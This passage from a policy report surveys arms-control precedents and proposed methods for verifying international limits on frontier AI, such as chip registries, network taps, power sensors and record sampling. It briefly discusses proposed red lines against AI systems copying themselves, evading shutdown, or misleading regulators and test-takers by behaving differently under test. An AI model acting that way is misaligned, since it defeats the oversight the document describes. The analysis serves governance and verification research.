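The Soviet government was building a new germ-weapons programme as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the start of work to about 1972. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than natural strains. For example, they tried to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed around 60,000 people, according to the Atlantic Council. The government kept the programme even more secret than nuclear weapons because the convention was about to make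 it illegal.

Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Much firmer evidence came in 1989, when a Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. The American and British governments confronted Moscow in May 1990 and received a false reply, which Biopreparat had helped to write. When Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov delivered the reply to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop.

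Pasechnik defected about 17 years after the programme began. In the repeated game's example, a state that expected to cheat for 17 years before being discovered would comply only if its annual discount factor were at least 0.96.

Soviet leaders may never have made such a calculation. Zilinskas traces the programme largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which lagged behind the West, and reportedly remarked that the party would pay for a weapon but not for ten drugs. The general in charge of the older germ-weapons programme supported him, and the Politburo left most military decisions to the defence ministry. Part of this account is reconstruction, because the official documents remain secret and the scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed were not cleared to know about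 top-level decisions. If it is right, a treaty partner has to worry about ambitious scientists and generals as well as national strategy.

Biology, like AI, is dual-use, but it is probably harder to monitor in one respect, because a modest laboratory can grow dangerous germs, while training a frontier model takes a large data centre. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add verification, but negotiators met 24 times over seven years without agreeing how.

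### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage. Spying for political or military purposes remained acceptable. The promise was never a treaty, and the Obama administration (2015) called it a "common understanding".

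China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the supporting arrangements. Each side would answer the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the responses, and the two governments would use a hotline to handle disputes over particular requests. The list includes no inspections, so each government had to judge the other's compliance from what it could find on hacked networks.

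The best public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American network security firm FireEye examined 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 into American organisations' networks and 80 elsewhere. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

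Fortune reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that some American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But the agreement probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. They dropped again just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity. Between the agreement and June 2016, 13 groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, though in several cases FireEye saw no sign that they took any data.

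Several other explanations fit the decline:

- *American pressure.* In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyber attacks, and shortly before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his administration was considering their use against China.
- *Reform inside China.* Xi was centralising military cyber operations and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which may have ended some unauthorised hacking.
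- *Publicity.* In 2013 FireEye traced years of corporate theft to a particular Chinese army unit. The company had reason to think well of this explanation, since it had published the research itself.
- *Better concealment.* Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) noted that the hackers might simply have become harder to detect.

FireEye attributed the decline to the first three and called the agreement one point in a change that had been under way for years. Its figures can't separate the effect of Xi's promise from the effect of the pressure, because the threat of sanctions was probably one reason he made the promise. The figures also depend on what the company could see, which varied with where it had customers.

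By 2018 parts of the American government were accusing China of breaking the 2015 agreement on espionage. The trade representative's office alleged a violation that spring. In July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence, as Mitchell reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (2018). In November, Attorney General Jeff Sessions said that China had obviously not kept its commitment, and a senior National Security Agency official said that hacking had picked up again over the previous year.

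The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) collects these statements along with reports from security companies. One company had seen dormant Chinese groups become active again. The update also relies on an indictment of Chinese intelligence officers over the theft of jet engine designs, which is weaker evidence because the hacking it describes ended in May 2015, before the promise. China rejected the American findings, and the agreement set up no neutral body to decide who was right.

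### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It used a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone as is popularly imagined, so each side could read and translate a written text before answering.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that they were only going to investigate. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 has a similar purpose. But governments can lie over a hotline, and they may not know at first whether an AI agent attacking foreign computers came from one of their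 own developers, whereas Johnson knew where his aircraft were going.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft from both sides flew threateningly close to ships. The Federation of American Scientists lists the rules that the two navies accepted:

- Ships would keep a safe distance from vessels they were watching and stay out of the other side's formations.
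- Neither side would simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Each would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft.

Complaints went through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations met every year to review the record. The agreement did not limit either navy's size or weapons.

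The U.S.–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea took only two nine-day sessions to negotiate. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to practical talks between naval staffs who worked away from political attention. Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect, according to Pedrozo (2012). Relations between the two countries were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop.

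The annual review went ahead in 1980 despite serious tension between the two countries. That April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Navy leaders considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser warned that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate, and argued that the review existed to deal with violations. The Americans went, but refused the lavish hospitality of earlier years.

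John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the United States raised them at these meetings. The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Both navies benefited, since a collision could hurt either of them.

The rules did not prevent every confrontation. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, in waters the Soviet Union considered its own. In 2016 Russian attack aircraft made low passes over an American destroyer in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies were still holding their consultations in May 2021, when they met in Moscow, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

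The agreement may not transfer well to other rivals. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* presents arguments against a U.S.-China version, including that general rules against collisions, which were missing in 1972, now make it unnecessary and that China's conduct in the South China Sea already violates its spirit. A further difference for AI is that sailors on both sides usually see the same encounter, whereas the victim of a cyber incident may not know who caused it.

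### Missile treaties with inspections

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. A total ban was easier to check than a ceiling would have been, because finding one banned missile would prove a violation.

Inspectors first confirmed the numbers each side had declared, then watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Some inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the other country, at Votkinsk in Russia or Magna in Utah, and checked what left through the gates. The factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could measure large containers and X-ray some of them.

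The treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped after 13 years, in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later explained how they thought Russia had concealed it. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher for missiles meant for ships. By their account, Russia tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one, which together allowed it to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this, said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Renewed inspections might not have exposed the missile, because the original ones covered only declared sites.

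New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. An inspector could choose a missile, and the host would open its front section with the warheads under covers, so the inspector could count them without seeing their design. This procedure is a practical answer to the problem Coe and Vaynman identify, in which monitoring reveals too much.

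New START's verification measures broke down before its limits expired. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in verification but said it would respect the limits, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Each country then had to rely on trust and on what its own satellites and spies could discover about the other's compliance.

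In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister promised restraint as long as the United States also stayed within the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American chief negotiator, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both gave up the limits.

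### Eight ways these commitments failed

1. **Undefined terms.** The 2015 promise covered theft intended to help companies. FireEye often saw hackers take information, such as navigational technology, that could serve an army as well as a business. Experts placed attacks on private defence contractors in a "gray area", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*.

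2. **Cheating that nobody outside can see.** The Soviet germ-weapons programme was hidden even from much of the Soviet state. Zilinskas points to a two-volume study based largely on interviews with senior Soviet military planners and analysts, in which the word "biological" never appears.

3. **One side easier to inspect than the other.** The United States ended its offensive germ-weapons programme in 1969 and let journalists watch it destroy the stocks. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured the former laboratories, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Americans had no comparable view of Soviet laboratories. American openness didn't reassure the Soviet side either, since the KGB, the Soviet security service, went on telling weapons scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons.

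4. **Dependence on particular leaders.** Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation, but senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to denying it. New START also suffered from a change of leaders. Trump called it a badly negotiated deal, as Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported, and chose to seek a new treaty instead of keeping the old limits.

5. **Linkage to trade disputes.** A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) listed Chinese hacking as the fourth of several grounds for tariffs. The others included pressure on American companies to hand over technology, so China could have stopped all commercial hacking and still faced tariffs. By September 2018 these covered about $250 billion of Chinese goods. China called the American measures "trade bullyism" and raised its own duties.

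6. **Lawful withdrawal.** The INF Treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and each party judged this for itself. New START needed no withdrawal, because its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021.

7. **Actors outside the agreement.** China never joined the INF Treaty and built many missiles of the kind it banned, which American officials cited as a further reason to leave. The Trump administration also wanted any successor to New START to address China's growing arsenal. China refused, arguing that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger stockpiles first.

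8. **Private firms and groups that the state does not fully control.** FireEye found contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals among Chinese hacking groups, and it often couldn't tell how far the government directed them. A state can therefore break such a promise without meaning to, or mean to and deny it. Private firms also attract false suspicion. Soviet officials claimed that the United States had secretly moved its germ-weapons work to companies and universities.

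Negotiators could reduce some of these problems through careful drafting, such as defining terms, keeping an agreement apart from trade disputes, or requiring a longer notice period. Hidden cheating is harder to deal with because the means to detect it may not exist, and no text can bind a country that declines to sign.

The eighth problem would be unusually serious for AI because most frontier models, unlike missiles, belong to private companies rather than armed forces. If a developer broke an agreement without its government's knowledge, the other side would probably suspect the government anyway.

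### What the cases cannot show

The few famous agreements are a small sample of the many that Vaynman counted. People remember them partly because they succeeded or failed dramatically, and accounts that start from the outcome tend to make it look inevitable. Undiscovered violations are missing from the record.

It is also impossible to know what would have happened without these agreements. Warships might have collided less often after 1972 anyway, because relations were improving. Russia might have built the disputed cruise missile even if the INF inspections had continued.

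The strongest checks applied to missiles, which are large and built in a few factories. Software has neither property. Biological weapons and hacking tools are closer to AI in this respect, and the agreements on them had almost no checks. These agreements therefore provide no clear case of rivals verifying a limit on anything like software. An AI agreement might avoid this problem by limiting chips and data centres, which inspectors can count.

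### The case that imperfect agreements still helped

Defenders of arms control argue that these agreements helped, without claiming that they worked perfectly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that agreements at their best make rivals more predictable and help them avoid costly build-ups. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, New START's verification gave each side insight into the other's forces, and losing it encourages military planners to assume the worst. The INF Treaty's collapse in 2019 did not bring back the missiles its parties had destroyed in the 1980s and 1990s.

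Even the Biological Weapons Convention may have done some good. It gave the American and British governments a legal basis for confronting Moscow in 1990, and it made the Soviet germ-weapons programme a violation that Yeltsin had to confess. But it didn't stop the Soviet Union from running that programme, the largest in the world, for most of two decades, and without Pasechnik the programme might have lasted longer. Zilinskas adds that Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

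Critics worry that a weak agreement could falsely reassure one side into disarming while the other cheats. How much this matters depends on what the honest side gives up. The United States had renounced germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because its officials considered them of little military use, so Soviet cheating harmed it less than it might have. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies gave up only dangerous manoeuvres. A country that paused frontier AI development while its rival continued in secret could lose a technology it considers essential to its security, so it would have much more reason to insist on verification first.

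## Technical studies of how compliance could be checked

If an agreement limited chips or data centres, inspectors could count them, but counting wouldn't show what the chips were running. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, whether any training run exceeded the agreed limit, and whether anyone was doing forbidden research.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on chips and what they run. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews but had not gone through formal peer review. It begins with declarations, in which the operators of large data centres report the chips they own and the work they run. Inspectors from a rival government or an international body would then confirm four things:

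- The operator really did the work it declared.
- The declared work obeys the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centres are missing from the declarations.

A state that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least able to detect it, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection at that weakest point. In one of Gan's examples, a 32% chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating. Inspectors with only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre would fall short of that level, even if they were almost certain to catch cheating in declared ones.

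Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four items on its own. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, which record data passing between machines, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. An agreement could combine several layers in case one fails. The study covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which spares small businesses and researchers from inspection but leaves their work unchecked.

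### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a violator may not need a single large data centre.

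To set up a registry, each government would declare its existing chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres to count the chips and install cameras. Manufacturers would register new chips as they left the factory, and owners would report later sales, moves and disposals. Inspectors would then check whether a random sample of chips was at the registered addresses. None of this requires new technology, so it could start as soon as governments let inspectors in. The hardest part would be accounting for chips sold before the registry began, some of which smugglers may have moved.

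Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip signals and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. This might suit a government willing to disclose which region its chips are in but not which building. However, the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would first need better protection against tampering.

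Satellite images, including infrared ones, can help locate large data centres. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement because a state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Electricity records are also inconclusive because many industries use a lot of power. But hiding a data centre requires extra contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal it. Inspectors could also visit data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

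### Looking inside the chips

Some AI chips already have security features that could help inspectors. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software, and the approved software could make the chip keep a signed record of the code and data used to produce a model. Confidential Computing isolates a calculation from the machine's owner. It could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights and prevent the developer from altering the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

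Existing security hardware probably wouldn't withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies that became known in 2024. Software updates usually can't repair a hardware flaw, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

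### Monitoring the chips from outside

Devices outside the chip avoid some of this difficulty because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing data centres. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a network tap for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

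1. The device computes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching originals to a secure facility. Altered data would no longer match.
4. The facility checks whether the declared work would really have produced that data, and reports the result without showing the data to the inspectors.

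Neither side has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The device also overwrites parts of each message where the operator could hide information, using random numbers that both sides help generate.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, but their paper presents a design and no working device. The tap would keep the results of secret work from leaving the data centre through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. Guards or cameras would have to make sure that nobody carried the results out.

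Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), places a secure "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip to check what the chip is doing. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, the processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work and control which other chips it communicates with. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends an open-source design that engineers could update as the rules changed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists among the first tasks still to be done an open-source processor design and reliable algorithms for deciding on the spot whether a chip's work complies.

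Inspectors could also re-run part of the declared work on chips they trust. For training, they would pick two consecutive saved versions of a model at random, repeat the training between them and compare the result with the second version. For inference, the everyday use of a finished model, they would regenerate a sample of its answers. Results can differ slightly between machines even when the operator is honest, so inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept. An operator might also fabricate records that pass this check. Researchers have proposed further tests to expose such records, but Baker and colleagues found only limited experiments on those tests.

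### A working test with electric current

Sensors are further along than most of these ideas because several research teams have tried them on real chips. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. During that time, the chip ran permitted inference, sat idle, trained a model openly, and trained one with the work disguised in five ways. He then fitted a statistical model to recordings of the permitted activity alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

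The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Two earlier experiments in 2026, which Kimpson summarises, relied on examples of training instead. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 97% accurate, but its detection rate fell as low as 48% against disguises missing from its examples. They restored the rate to at least 98% with a second test. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98% accurate, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% against disguises missing from its examples.

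Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving strangely at the same time, but an experiment on one chip can't show how well that would work. The model he trained was also tiny compared with frontier models, and his disguises didn't adapt to the monitor, whereas a government's probably would.

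The monitor also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which they would notice. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble. Testing the monitor on known training runs exposes some of these failures, but not all.

### Checking a limit on training

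Inspectors would enforce a limit on training by adding up a data centre's available computing time, subtracting the time used by declared work they had confirmed, and checking whether enough remained for a forbidden run. An alternative is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not access to the developer's code.

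A hypothetical example shows what checking a sample of records could find. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre with 100,000 chips declares only inference for 30 days. Its chips run for a total of 72 million chip-hours, with one record per chip-hour. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run at the limit would take 69 million chip-hours, or 96% of that total.

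The inspectors re-run k records chosen at random. If a fraction p of the records is false and re-running a false record always exposes it, their chance of finding at least one is **1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**. Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to show that 3,200 checks would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence. In the invented data centre, 3,200 checks would give these results:

| Training hidden under false records | Share of records | Chance of detection |
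|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of the limit) | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 10²³ operations | 0.096% | 95% |
| 10²² operations | 0.0096% | 27% |
| 10²¹ operations | 0.00096% | 3% |

A modest sample would almost certainly expose a hidden run near the limit but would probably miss a small experiment. Detecting 10²¹ hidden operations with 95% confidence would take about 311,000 checks. In a data centre ten times larger, 3,200 checks would still detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence, but that 0.1% would represent ten times as much computing.

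The check also can't find work that left no record, so the inspectors would need sensors or taps to confirm that the records covered everything the chips did. It doesn't show whether accurately declared work was dangerous, or whether honestly declared training at several sites was part of one larger run. It provides no information about undeclared data centres.

### Evidence from people

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could reveal any of the violations above. Frontier models also take many people to build; Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular face-to-face meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer couldn't easily prevent contact between the two.

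It is unclear how well this would work against a government that used a small, carefully vetted team. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for about 17 years before Pasechnik defected. AI developers may need fewer people as their models do more of the research, although someone would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. But their findings are harder to use in public, because other states can't easily confirm them and an agency may not want to reveal how it got them.

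### Why limits on research are harder to check

Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same computing power, so a cap on compute becomes less effective over time. Some proposals for halting AI development would therefore restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce such restrictions. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and starts from the view that building superintelligence too early would be extremely dangerous.

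The main difficulty is that useful research can require very little computing capacity. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. That is the smallest amount in the table above, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. An algorithm is also easier to hide or steal than a data centre, since it may be only a small piece of knowledge.

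Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier for inspectors to detect. Inspectors would also have relatively few people to monitor, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands are able to advance frontier AI. That advantage would disappear if AI systems did the research themselves, because they are easy to copy and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

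Scher lists 28 possible measures, including some that prevent violations instead of detecting them. Eight concern secret projects, 12 concern declared organisations such as AI companies, five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated tools that would search research code and AI conversations for signs of forbidden work and show a human only the suspicious results.

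He also suggests using the limits on chips to help enforce the limits on research. A secret team might discover a better training method on a small hidden cluster, but it would probably want a large data centre to exploit the discovery. If inspectors reviewed all training in large data centres for unfamiliar methods, the team could use its discovery only on hidden chips.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since a violator could use them to run experiments and AI systems that do research. He warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate science. He estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this range speculative.

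The paper leaves open which research an agreement would forbid, and that choice would greatly affect how hard compliance is to check. Sensors can often distinguish training from inference, so a ban on all training would be comparatively easy to monitor. They would have much more trouble distinguishing a forbidden experiment from a permitted one.

### Inspecting secret work

Inspection becomes harder when developers work for the state. An intelligence agency won't show a rival the questions it asks a model, and re-running a model's work normally requires its secret weights. Entering a military data centre could reveal what else is there. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that an agreement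 may have to cover even those uses.

Their main solution is a mutually verified data centre, which both sides would inspect and which could be in a neutral country. It would run checks on secret material and release only the findings. Baker and colleagues describe a similar facility in which the inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, so the host couldn't falsify a test. The host would control the building and everything that left it, so the inspectors might take away only a "pass" or "fail".

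The inspectors might also want to hide their test questions so that the developer can't prepare a model for them. But the developer would then worry that the questions were designed to extract secrets. Limiting how much information the inspectors receive reduces this risk. Baker and colleagues also consider using AI systems as inspectors, since their memory can be erased afterwards, though it is uncertain when they will be reliable enough.

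Both governments would still need to trust the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single way of checking chips for deliberate sabotage is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Their tap avoids this problem when collecting evidence, but the facility that analyses the data would still need computers that the inspectors trust.

A simpler precaution is to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Inspectors could then visit without seeing unrelated military work. Governments would have to plan for this before building the data centres, and it wouldn't help where the AI work itself was secret.

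Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, to help inspectors judge whether a government was behind a company's violation. A government would look less complicit if it reported the violation promptly and more complicit if it stayed silent.

### What is ready and what is not

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Inspectors could start now if governments let them in | A reliable record of older and smuggled chips |
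| Security features in chips | Commercial versions and a small pilot | Protection against well-resourced states |
| Network taps and guarantee processors | Designs | Built devices that have survived serious attacks |
| Re-running sampled work | Limited experiments | Facilities both sides trust and better tests for fabricated records |
| Current sensors | Experiments on real chips | Trials in a large data centre against an adaptive operator |
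| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long use in other fields | Evidence that they work against a secretive state |
| Automated review of research code | Similar tools that look for bugs | Proof that the developer has submitted all its code |

Estimates of how long these methods will take to develop are expert judgements. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of their methods needed years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one version of a guarantee processor in less than two years. Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

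Making the monitoring hardware could add to the delay, because precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and two million H100s in 2024. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024. IFP, an American policy institute, wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry that would build test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' compute without their help.

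Scher and Thiergart argue that if governments needed an agreement before the verification technology was ready, they could often compensate by giving inspectors more physical access.

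## Proposed red lines, draft treaties and conditions for ending them

Scientists, campaigners and policy researchers have proposed several kinds of rules for verification methods to check, from short lists of forbidden capabilities to full draft treaties.

### Red lines

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines at a meeting in Beijing. No AI system should:

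- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, issued on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. According to the OECD, more than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, along with more than 50 organisations. The letter doesn't name specific lines, as the encyclopaedia article *Global call for AI red lines* notes, but press reports gave examples. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* mentioned AI that impersonates humans or replicates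 itself. Inside Telecom's *AI governance solutions for a safer future* added control of nuclear weapons, irreversible mass surveillance and systems that evade human shutdown.

A red line is precise enough to be testable if two rival laboratories could run the same experiment and agree on the result. Few of these proposals currently meet that standard.

| Proposed line | Could a tester check it? |
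|---|---|
| Copying itself without approval | Largely. A tester can put a model in a sealed network and see whether it copies itself to another machine. |
| Impersonating a human | Largely. A tester can ask the model in many conversations whether it is human. |
| Evading shutdown | Partly. A model that recognises the test may behave differently in real use. |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Only once the parties define "substantially". |
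| Costly cyberattacks | Only once the parties agree how much damage is serious. |
| Control of nuclear weapons | The rule is clear, but a rival can't inspect the command system. |
| Undue power, irreversible mass surveillance | No. Both depend on political judgement. |
| Misleading regulators | Hardest of all. A model that could do this might use the ability to pass the test. |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that, even with a good test, governments often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it. This is why most detailed proposals limit computing power, which a government can measure before training starts.

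Governments had made little visible progress by mid-2026. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) described efforts towards an international agreement as still in very early stages, with about half a year left before the Global Call's deadline.

### Three designs for an agreement

The most complete text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* instead describes four institutions that would grow out of existing national rules. Plan A, the proposal behind Gan's clock model, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation.

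| | Draft treaty | Four institutions | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | US and China first, then as many states as possible | US and its allies first | US and China first, then other states with major AI programmes or a role in chip supply |
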